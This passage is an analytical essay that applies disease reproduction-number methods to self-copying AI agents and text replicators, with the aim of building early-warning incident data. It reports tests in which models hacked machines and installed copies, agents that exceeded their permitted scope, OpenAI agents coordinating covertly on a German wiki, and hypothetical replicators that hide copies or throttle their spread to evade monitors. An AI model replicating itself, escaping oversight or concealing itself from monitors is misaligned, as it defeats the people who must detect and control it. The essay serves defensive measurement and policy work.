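*A sticky situation* describes such an analysis for 30 countries that were eliminating malaria or had eliminated it. They had recorded 249,250 imported cases and 4,993 local ones. The yearly estimates of R averaged about 0.04, and about 85% were below 0.01. A few large outbreaks accounted for much of the average. At R = 0.04, 100 imported cases lead to about four local cases. At R = 0.95, which is also below the threshold, they would lead to 1,900.

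An average transmission rate can hide places where malaria still spreads easily. In *Estimating spatiotemporally varying malaria reproduction numbers in a near elimination setting*, Routledge, Romero Chevéz and colleagues (2018) developed a method to estimate how many people each case infected. They applied it to confirmed cases in El Salvador from 2010 to 2016 to track how transmission varied over time and between places.

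As with measles, these estimates describe R with control in place, so they don't show what R would be if health workers did less. A programme that wants to cut back could do so in one district first, keep surveillance there unchanged, and check whether imported cases cause more local ones than before.

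## Do the conditions for a warning hold for self-copying AI agents?

Warning methods for diseases work best when imported cases keep arriving independently, R changes slowly, cases behave alike and reporting stays steady. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can copy themselves, but they know much less about how a population of copies would behave outside a test.

### What counts as a copy

An AI agent combines a model, a large set of learned numbers called *weights*, with software that lets the model use tools. A *weight replicator* is an agent that installs a copy of its weights and software on another machine and starts it running. A *text replicator* is text that leads AI assistants to pass it on, for example by writing it into a document that another assistant will read. It spreads through assistants that people already run, so it needs no machine of its own.

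For both, R counts only the working copies that a copy causes before someone removes it or it stops by itself. Imports include copies that a person starts and an agent's first escape from the place where people were running it.

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model AI populations and count a new system only once it is running and can help to add others. Copied weights alone don't count, and an agent and its internal helpers count as one. In the simplest version of the model, each agent makes one attempt to add agents per interval. The attempt succeeds with probability q and then adds κ agents on average, while a fraction μ of existing agents is lost in each interval. R is therefore κq/μ.

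### What the replication tests found

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, an early set of tests for self-replication. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, taking a model's weights, installing them and keeping them running. They concluded that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the separate steps.

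A year later, Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), telling agents to break into a vulnerable machine and install a working model there. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a model able to answer requests.

| Model attempting the task | Excluding refusals | Counting refusals as failures |
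|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

An agent that refuses makes no copies, so the last column is closer to what R depends on, unless someone has trained the refusals out of the model.

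The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which their developers keep private. They installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, so the 81% for Opus 4.6 would not apply to the next generation. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked further machines with different weaknesses, they succeeded in 9% and then 6% of attempts, excluding refusals. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three machines in succession in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, before the researchers stopped it.

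The targets were easy. The researchers told the agent where to find each one, and each had one simple weakness, no further defences and the powerful graphics chips that the model needed. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the real internet would probably be the main obstacle.

In Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) judged that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable model whose weights anyone can download, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They also expected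 such a replicator to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. But the simulated devices required no login and were too small to run the model directing the copying, which ran on a separate server. Anthropic's researchers therefore called the result an upper bound. In another experiment, they ran a model across 15 television boxes at 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or about 34,000 a day.

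Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication or hacking and that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. His criticism seriously weakens any claim that such replicators could already spread through real homes. It matters less for the trend, because an easy test can still show that newer models do better than older ones. Security experts told Live Science that they worried less about AI acting out of control by itself than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. This distinction matters for R mainly at the start, because a replicator released by a criminal counts as an imported case like any other.

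Text replicators have spread further in simulations. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes OpenAI's September 2026 report that self-copying texts had emerged while it was training models against attacks. The texts copied themselves into emails, files and chat messages, but OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

The same paper reports its own experiments, in which simulated people asked their assistants to read and write shared documents. In groups of 30 assistants, three planted documents led to 60% to 100% of the group becoming infected. Assistants infected early each passed the infection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, and R fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained. These values are for texts that an automated search had refined for each model. For one model, the search took 4,002 trial jobs.

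Crawley and Tanaka wrote in October 2026 that nobody had yet observed an AI population take off, and no news report since then appears to confirm a replicating population outside a test. The nearest real event is a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated for several days through an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Crawley and Tanaka count recruiting agents that were already running as growth, even though no model weights moved. A record of incidents would need a rule for how to count such cases.

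### Why success in a test is not R

A test measures how often an agent succeeds once it has a target. R also depends on how many suitable machines each copy finds and how long it lasts:

R = machines found per day × chance of success × days before removal

The table combines success rates from Air and colleagues with invented search rates. They cite ten days as the typical time a company takes to detect an intruder.

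| Suitable machines found | Chance of success | Time before removal | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 81% | 10 days | 194 |
| One an hour | 6% | 10 days | 14 |
| One a day | 81% | 1 day | 0.81 |
| One a month | 81% | 10 days | 0.27 |

If targets were as plentiful as in the first two rows, even Opus 4 would be far above the threshold, but if Opus 4.6 found one suitable machine a month, it would be far below. Nobody has measured the search rate, so the tests barely constrain R.

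A replicator's doubling time in the absence of removals doesn't determine whether R exceeds 1 either. If the household replicator's were three days, each copy would make about 0.23 new ones a day, and defenders would keep R below 1 by removing copies in less than 4.3 days on average. This may be hard on devices that nobody monitors.

*AgentWorm* (2026) shows how much a projection can depend on its assumptions. It estimates an R0 of 21 to 32 for an attack that spreads between agents. The estimate uses success rates from tests, but it assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that people clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. If they cleaned up half instead, the paper's formula would give an R0 of about 1.6 to 2.4. If each agent also contacted only one other per cycle, R0 would be 0.5 to 0.9, and the attack would die out even though its success rate in tests was unchanged.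 *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats R0 as something to estimate in each deployment, because benchmark results alone can't determine it.

Some proposed warnings rely on test scores alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends a safety score of 0.4 as an early-warning threshold for self-replication, and several Qwen models had already scored below it. A low score can be a reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't measure how many machines the model could reach or how readily its copies would be removed, so 0.4 has no fixed relation to R = 1.

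### Are imports frequent and independent?

Imports could come from agents that copy themselves unasked, but how often they do depends heavily on the situation. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), two Qwen models copied themselves in every run of one test where agents managed computing services under pressure. However, Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute as finding no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. People may therefore start most imports, at least at first.

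Such imports are unlikely to be independent. A criminal group might launch hundreds of copies in one campaign and none for the next six months. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that 506 posts carrying hidden instructions for AI readers appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These could be 506 imports, one person posting 506 times, or a few texts that agents passed on, and each possibility would imply a different R.

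Accidental escapes may also happen in batches. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes test environments that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found agents going beyond the permitted scope 19 times in one evaluation. Two of these events involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved one or more models from another company.

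These agents strayed out of bounds without copying themselves, but the first escapes by self-copying agents could share causes in the same way. If the outcomes of 19 escapes had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as two independent escapes. Analysts would do better to group escapes by cause and treat each group as one event when calculating uncertainty.

### Does R change slowly enough?

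One reason to expect sudden change is that a new model can be much more capable than the one before it. In Air and colleagues' test, success rose about fivefold between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which were released three months apart. If the supply of machines and the speed of removal stayed the same, an improvement of that size would take any replicator with an R above 0.2 past the threshold in one step. Models that anyone can download have also improved abruptly. Qwen3.5-35B failed the task in all 25 attempts, while its successor of the same size completed it in 4 of 31.

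R could change gradually because a release affects only one of its factors, and others change more slowly. Owners patch machines over weeks or months, companies replace hardware over years, and people take time to adopt new assistants. Suppose a text would infect two more assistants if everyone it reached used a vulnerable one. R is then twice the share of people who use a vulnerable assistant. If that share rose by 10 percentage points a year, R would take two and a half years to rise from 0.5 to 1.

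Gradual uptake of new models protects much less against weight replicators. If only one import in 100 uses a new model, the average R may barely move. But copies of the new model carry the same weights, so that one import can start sustained spread if the new model's R is above 1. Slow uptake delays the first dangerous import, but it doesn't make R rise slowly. Analysts should therefore estimate R separately for each model, although this leaves very little data on a new one.

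Patching may also have a less lasting effect on self-copying AI agents than on ordinary malware. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues note that patching can halt a traditional worm (a program that copies itself between computers) because the worm exploits predetermined weaknesses. They built an AI-driven worm that devises an attack for each machine it meets. Closing one weakness would lower this worm's R, but it could still use others.

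One advantage of short-lived copies for early warning is that their numbers settle quickly. If each copy lasts a day and R rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 over a year, the counts keep up with R until it reaches about 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a week-long infection. Small steps in R would also be visible, provided R paused below 1 after each one. The risk is a single large step. Comparing new models in the same controlled test before release would reveal such a step sooner than any count of incidents.

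### Are the copies alike?

Weight replicators can copy their weights exactly, so in this respect their copies are more alike than people with measles. But the copies run on different machines, so one on a powerful server inside a large company may find many targets, while one on an isolated television box finds none.

Text replicators can change as they spread, because assistants summarise and reword what they read. With one model in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 98% of assistants adopted the attack's goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to pass it on. Counting every affected assistant as a working copy would overstate the number of cases.

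Transmission was also unequal. In the groups of 30, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, and the 20% that infected the most caused 69% of the infections. These figures are close to what the negative binomial model predicts at k = 1, so transmission was less unequal than for measles in the United States, where k was 0.28. Transmission in real networks could be more unequal, since some shared documents have thousands of readers.

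It may be hard to tell when a chain of text replicators has ended. One document kept infecting assistants for 41 time steps, and some lines of infection paused for more than 20 steps before resuming. An assistant whose memory has been cleared can be infected again if it later reads another infected document. An investigator who declared a chain finished during one of these pauses would undercount its infections and underestimate R.

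Copies of one model can also fail together. A provider could change the model behind thousands of assistants in a day, and the main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* stops working if the attacker's server goes offline. Either event would make case numbers fall sharply without any gradual change in R.

The branching model also assumes that one case doesn't affect how many new cases another causes. Cooperating agents would break this assumption. Crawley and Tanaka suppose that agents share discoveries, so a larger group is more likely to succeed. In their example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts but need 20% for the population to grow, so R is 0.5. If the group grew to 100 with the same model, R would be about 0.78, and beyond about 463 agents it would exceed 1.

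A record of small groups dying out would then be falsely reassuring, as in the disease models where a large influx can establish an infection at an R below 1. It is unknown whether such a threshold exists in reality. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a larger group is no easier to detect, but defenders might well notice 463 agents sooner than 16. Their evidence that success rises with group size comes from other tasks, such as reproducing software. They recommend testing larger groups gradually, in controlled environments, and repeating the estimate for each new generation of models.

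### Is reporting steady?

Much of the public record comes from the companies that own the models, and they learn of some incidents only when someone else checks. In the UK evaluation, for example, the Institute told OpenAI about the events nine days after the test began. The Hugging Face hack, the Anthropic incidents and the UK findings all became public within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. This clustering could reflect more incidents, closer checking or both.

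Replication also resembles ordinary work, since AI companies routinely transfer large models and start servers to run them, as Air and colleagues point out. The agents in their study moved the weights in several ways, so a monitor looking for one pattern would miss some copies, and the reporting probability ρ would fall whenever a new model tended to use a different method. Better monitoring would raise ρ, but it would also tend to speed up removal and lower R, so reports could rise while the danger fell.

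### Copies that adapt or hide

An agent that fails to copy itself can work out why and try something else, whereas a virus mutates without aim and most of its mutations don't help it spread. The agent's R could therefore rise within a single chain of copies, without a new model or a change in defences.

An agent could also conceal its copies. As shown earlier, a fall in ρ can cancel out a rise in R and leave the average number of reports unchanged. That would be a coincidence for a disease, but a replicator that is learning to avoid detection would cause both changes at once, because a copy that escapes notice lasts longer and has more time to make others.

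A replicator might even limit its own spread at first, making few copies while it was easy to remove and then copying itself rapidly after reaching better-hidden machines. All the early chains would be small, and R would jump when the agents changed their behaviour. Because chain sizes reflect only what copies have done so far, they would be a poor guide to what such an agent will do next, although they are a good guide to how measles will spread under the same conditions.

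None of the experiments described here shows a replicator hiding in this way, and the UK Institute's finding of no spontaneous attempts suggests that current agents have little tendency to start replicating on their own. A person could still instruct an agent to spread quietly. The methods used for diseases therefore work better for accidental and careless replicators than for ones that a competent attacker has designed to avoid being recorded.

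## What incident data would show AI replicators nearing self-sustaining spread?

Estimating R from chain sizes requires the total number of imports and the total number of further copies they led to. None of the public AI incident records described below gives either total. Some count news stories and others count serious injuries, so a harmless agent that copied itself twice before someone shut it down might not appear in any of them.

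### What to record about each copy

The fields in this table are an inference from the methods used for diseases, not an official standard.

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Which copy caused this one | R, and how unequally copies spread (k) |
| Whether it was an import, and from which launch or escape | Telling more launches apart from more copying |
| When it started, and when it stopped or someone removed it | Copies made per day, and how far removal could slow before R reaches 1 |
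| Model version, or the exact wording of a text replicator | A separate R for each version |
| Type of machine or assistant | Finding settings where copies spread faster than average |
| How someone found it | Correcting for large chains being easier to notice |
| How many machines people checked, and how thoroughly | Telling more copies apart from more searching |

The log also has to include imports that made no copies. These are the least newsworthy incidents, but without them R looks too high.

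*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) covers much of the data such a log would need. It recommends what incident reports should include and what developers should keep for investigators, including activity logs, system details and information about the agent's tools. Investigators would use these records to work out why an incident happened, but the activity logs could also show when a copy started and what started it.

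### Forty imports and sixty copies

Suppose a one-year log lists 40 imports and 60 further copies, and every chain in it has ended. The 100 copies made 60 new ones, so R is 60/100, or 0.6.

If all copies are about equally good at spreading, the standard error is about 0.08, and R is clearly below 1. If a few copies do most of the spreading, with k = 0.1, the standard error is about 0.20, and the true R could be from about 0.2 to 1. An analyst can use the field that records which copy produced each new one to estimate k instead of guessing it.

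The model version can change the conclusion. Suppose the log divides like this, with every copy running the same model as the one that made it:

| | Imports | Further copies | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Newer model | 10 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Both | 40 | 60 | 0.6 |

The newer model's estimate is much closer to the threshold than the average is. If replicators all make copies at about the same rate, the gap between the models is about 2.6 standard errors, which would rarely arise by chance. If a few replicators make most of the copies (k = 0.1), the gap is less than one standard error, and the analyst would need more imports of the newer model before drawing any conclusion.

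Start and removal times show what could push R over the threshold. If the 100 copies lasted five days on average, they ran for 500 days in total. They made 60 new copies, so each made an average of 0.12 a day. At that rate, R would reach 1 if copies lasted 8.3 days on average. A security team already struggling to remove copies within a week would have good reason to worry, even though R was only 0.6.

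Small gaps in the log can change the estimate. If investigators couldn't trace the origin of 15 of the 60 copies and recorded them as imports, the estimate would fall from 0.6 to 0.45. If they had missed 20 imports that made no copies, the true figure would be 0.5.

### How little silence proves

Suppose ten imports have occurred and none made a copy. The obvious estimate of R is zero, but R could be well above zero, because all ten may have failed by chance.

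If copying is even, an import makes no copies with probability e^(−R), so all ten fail with probability e^(−10R). This is below 5% when R is above 0.3, so ten failures rule out a higher R at the 95% level. If copying is uneven, one import fails with probability (1 + R/k)^(−k). With k = 0.1, all ten fail with probability 1/(1 + 10R), which is below 5% only when R is above 1.9. Ten failures are then compatible with a replicator far above the threshold, because even at R = 1.9 about three in four imports would make no copies.

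The table gives the highest R consistent with each number of failed imports. The middle column uses the k estimated for measles in the United States.

| Imports, all without copies | Even copying | k = 0.28 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

A lack of onward spread becomes informative after fairly few imports. Twenty imports that all fail to spread rule out sustained spread even at k = 0.1, and by fifty the value of k hardly matters.

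That holds only if the imports were independent and someone would have noticed any copies. If all ten came from one launch with the same faulty script, they are closer to a single failure, which at best, with even copying, rules out only an R above 3. If investigators would have found only half of the copies, each limit in the table doubles, so ten apparent failures would be consistent with an R of up to 0.6 with even copying and up to 3.8 at k = 0.1.

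### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

A 2026 incident shows how hard it can be to estimate R even with a lot of evidence. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSE Wiki, a nearly abandoned German-language site for programmers. The researchers, from the Nightingale Collective and elsewhere, concluded that OpenAI was running the agents internally on timed web-search tasks and that the agents used the wiki to share answers. OpenAI later confirmed the incident.

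The main dates are:

- *24 May:* the agents' first successful post on the wiki.
- *2 June:* a moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam.
- *16 June:* activity jumps. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, counts about 13,000 edits over the following week.
- *21 June:* internet addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time.
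- *22 June:* the posts stop, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.
- *Late August:* the researchers find the posts while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*.

The surge of 16 June could have happened without any agent copying itself, even though it looks like an epidemic taking off on a graph. OpenAI may have launched more agents that day. If a developer goes from launching 100 agents a day to 1,000 and each posts twice, daily posts rise from 200 to 2,000. Agents that were already running may also have discovered the wiki, or each agent may have started to post more often.

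Counting agents instead of posts doesn't solve this. The posts carried 3,700 different names that agents had given themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Even if each name belonged to a separate agent, R would depend on how many of them OpenAI launched. If OpenAI launched them all, every agent was an import and R was zero. If it launched one and the others all descended from it, the formula would give an R of 0.9997. The posts fit either explanation, though the first is much more plausible because the agents were working on tasks OpenAI had set.

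Lacsina's *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that, at the peak, agents were creating about 400 pages a day while the wiki's administrator deleted about 100. The ratio of 4 between these figures isn't a reproduction number, because the pages didn't create agents.

The posts would still have acted somewhat like text replicators if reading one led an agent to join the wiki and write posts that drew in others. Crawley and Tanaka would count that kind of recruitment as growth. Willison notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the agents found this wiki. He raises the possibility that training had built knowledge of it into the model, so later agents started out knowing where to look. In that case, training would have caused the surge, rather than one agent drawing in the next.

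OpenAI could probably settle the question with records of how many agents it launched each day and what each agent had read before its first post. Von Arx and colleagues could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, and they note that a few deleted pages are permanently lost.

The end of the episode is no more informative about R. The posts stopped a day after the first visits linked to OpenAI, probably because the company intervened. When one owner can switch off every agent at once, a sudden fall shows that the owner acted, not that R was below 1.

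The count changed again when volunteers began searching. Within a week of the report's release, they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers usually couldn't tell which company's agents had written them. A plot of known sites by discovery date would show a steep rise in September, although the wiki activity had ended by early July.

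### What existing records count

The public databases reduced the same episode to a few entries. The AI Incident Database lists it as one incident, *Incident 1668*, dated 24 May, with three reports attached. A "report" is an article or statement about the incident, so the number of reports measures publicity. The database also groups later incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one as "variants". That avoids clutter, but an estimate of R depends on the later cases.

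The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor with AI-written descriptions. At least three of its entries cover the wiki, and two of them give impossible dates. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the activity to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. A third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), merges the activity with the attack on Hugging Face, which Von Arx and colleagues believe a different group of agents carried out. An analyst who treated these entries as a time series would count three incidents in three different years.

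Developers have information that journalists lack, and reporting laws can draw on it. But California's law, which already applies, would usually not cover a subcritical replicator that hurt nobody, which is the kind of case a warning depends on. Under the law's definitions, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage.

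The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The small open models that have copied themselves in laboratory tests probably took far fewer to train. Developers can report incidents with smaller models but don't have to, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may never hear about copies running elsewhere.

Even full compliance would not produce an estimate of R. According to the reporting rules, also on Counsel Stack, developers have 15 days to report an incident, and a report must contain four things:

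- the date
- the reasons the incident qualifies
- a short description
- whether it involved internal use of the model

The developer doesn't have to report which copy produced which, or how long each one lasted. The reports are confidential, but the state will publish an anonymised summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The public can also submit reports, through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

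The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and the same four items but allows only 72 hours for reporting. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the first yearly summary is due in 2028. Faster reports help in an emergency, but they don't improve an estimate of R if their contents stay the same. Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

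The European Union's rules may reach further. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki incident but wouldn't say when. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American laws passed so far would not cover such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident doesn't clearly fit either category. A model that copied its own weights out of a company would be easier to classify as a breach.

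These laws may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed California's law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing that law, says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. For replicators, it would be more useful to extend reporting to incidents that are not serious.

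Companies also disclose incidents voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). If staff report more under the new process, disclosures could rise even if the models behave no worse.

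METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how strongly a list of incidents depends on what companies disclose. It contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, and 13 of those 21 cases involve a single model, Mythos Preview. A company that publishes nothing would contribute no cases, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models behave worst. METR also selected 18 cases from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in its own tests, because they were the most interesting. Choosing cases this way is a sensible way to show what agents can do, but the list can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

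Decoy machines, which security researchers call *honeypots*, look vulnerable and record whoever breaks in, so their data doesn't depend on disclosure. A network of decoys that stayed the same size for years would give a much steadier count than news reports do. But decoys are poor at detecting small chains. If 1% of the machines a replicator can reach are decoys, a chain with ten successful break-ins has about a 10% chance of hitting one. A decoy also doesn't show how many copies came before the one it recorded, or whether a person launched the attack directly.

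| Source | What it counts | Main gap for estimating R |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Publicly reported events | Groups repeat cases together and rarely learns of failed copies |
| OECD monitor | Events in the news | Duplicates and wrong dates |
| California and New York | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic damage and some kinds of deception | Harmless copying and links between copies |
| European Union | Serious incidents with the most powerful models | Minor incidents, and details that stay private |
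| Company disclosures | What a company notices and chooses to publish | Number of agents launched and how hard anyone looked |
| Decoy machines | Break-ins at the decoys | Most small chains, and who started them |

### When better replicators are harder to find

The gaps so far would be manageable if they stayed constant. Concealment is worse because it can grow as R rises.

Forty imports lead to a total of 40/(1 − R) copies, including the imports, and defenders see a fraction ρ of them. Suppose R is 0.5 and ρ is 50%, which gives 80 copies and 40 reports. A later model hides better, so R rises to 0.8 and ρ falls to 10%, which gives 200 copies but only 20 reports. Reports have halved while the number of copies has risen 2.5-fold, and an official looking at the reports might conclude that defences were working.

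R can rise entirely because copies hide better, even if the model is no better at breaking into machines. If each copy makes 0.1 new ones a day, extending the average life of a copy from five days to eight raises R from 0.5 to 0.8.

Removal times can mislead in the same way, because defenders can record them only for copies they find. Suppose one kind of replicator lasts two days and another lasts 20, and both make 0.1 copies a day. The first has an R of 0.2 and the second an R of 2. If nearly all the recorded removals are of the first kind, an estimate of R from the log will be far below the threshold of 1, even though the second kind is already above it.

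METR's list has a version of this problem. METR notes that none of its 44 incidents involved an agent taking effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is mildly reassuring about current agents, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to make the list. METR also says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

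Analysts can measure how much they are missing in at least two ways, both of which other fields already use:

- *Compare two independent searches.* Suppose one team finds 40 copies, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%, so its 30 finds suggest about 100 copies in all. Together the teams found only 58.
- *Plant test cases.* A company could hide 50 harmless programs that imitate a replicator's activity in its own network without telling its security team. If the team finds 30, ρ is about 60%.

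Both methods underestimate the number of undetected copies if real replicators hide in ways that neither team looks for or that the test programs don't imitate. A company would have to update its test programs with each new model, and a fall in the share of test programs found would be a warning.

### Measuring R without waiting for incidents

Alternatively, researchers can let agents copy themselves in a sealed network that nothing can escape, and observe every copy. They can also vary how well the machines are defended. Repeating the experiment with each new model before its release would reveal a sudden rise in R sooner than any count of incidents.

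As with the replication tests described earlier, the absolute value of R in a sealed network is a poor guide to R on the internet, where the supply of vulnerable machines and the speed of removal differ. Comparing models is more useful. If an older model's R, estimated from incident data, is 0.6 and a newer model makes twice as many copies in the same sealed network, a reasonable first guess for the newer model's R is 1.2. Because this guess assumes the advantage carries over to real machines, it isn't a measurement of R in the wild, but it is a reason to delay a release and investigate.

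Removal times are another part of the estimate, and they can be tracked without any replicators. Companies could report how long the human intruders and ordinary malware they already deal with last on different kinds of machines. If tests in a sealed network suggest that a model makes 0.12 copies a day, a typical removal time of five days gives an R of 0.6, and one of ten days gives 1.2. Human intruders may be easier or harder to find than AI agents, which is another reason to use planted test cases as a check.

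None of these methods replaces the others. A sealed network can give early warning of a jump between models, while incident logs could show a slow rise caused by weaker defences or wider use. If their estimates differ widely, one of their assumptions is wrong, and acting on the higher estimate would be safer until someone finds out which.

### Who could put the data together

No organisation sees a whole chain of copies. A developer knows how many agents it launched, a cloud company knows when a rented machine started and stopped, and a security firm may find a copy on a customer's server. If the first copy ran in one company's data centre and the second on somebody's home device, each would look like an isolated case to whoever found it. The organisation pooling the data needs the individual records, because yearly totals can't show which copy produced which.

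An independent evaluator could do this. Companies anonymously shared two of the incidents on METR's list, which suggests that firms will tell a trusted outsider things they won't publish. But David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such evaluators depend on the companies for access and may want to stay on good terms with them.

A government body would have more power to demand records. Both state laws already let officials share incident reports with other parts of government, so the reports could legally be pooled, but they now contain too little information. Cloud companies and security firms would also have to take part, and neither law requires them to report unless they develop frontier models themselves.

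The body could keep the records confidential and still publish, for each model, the number of imports, the number of further copies, the average time copies lasted and the number of machines checked. The first two are enough for a rough estimate of R. The other two would help outsiders judge whether removal was slowing and whether a month with few reports meant fewer copies or less searching.
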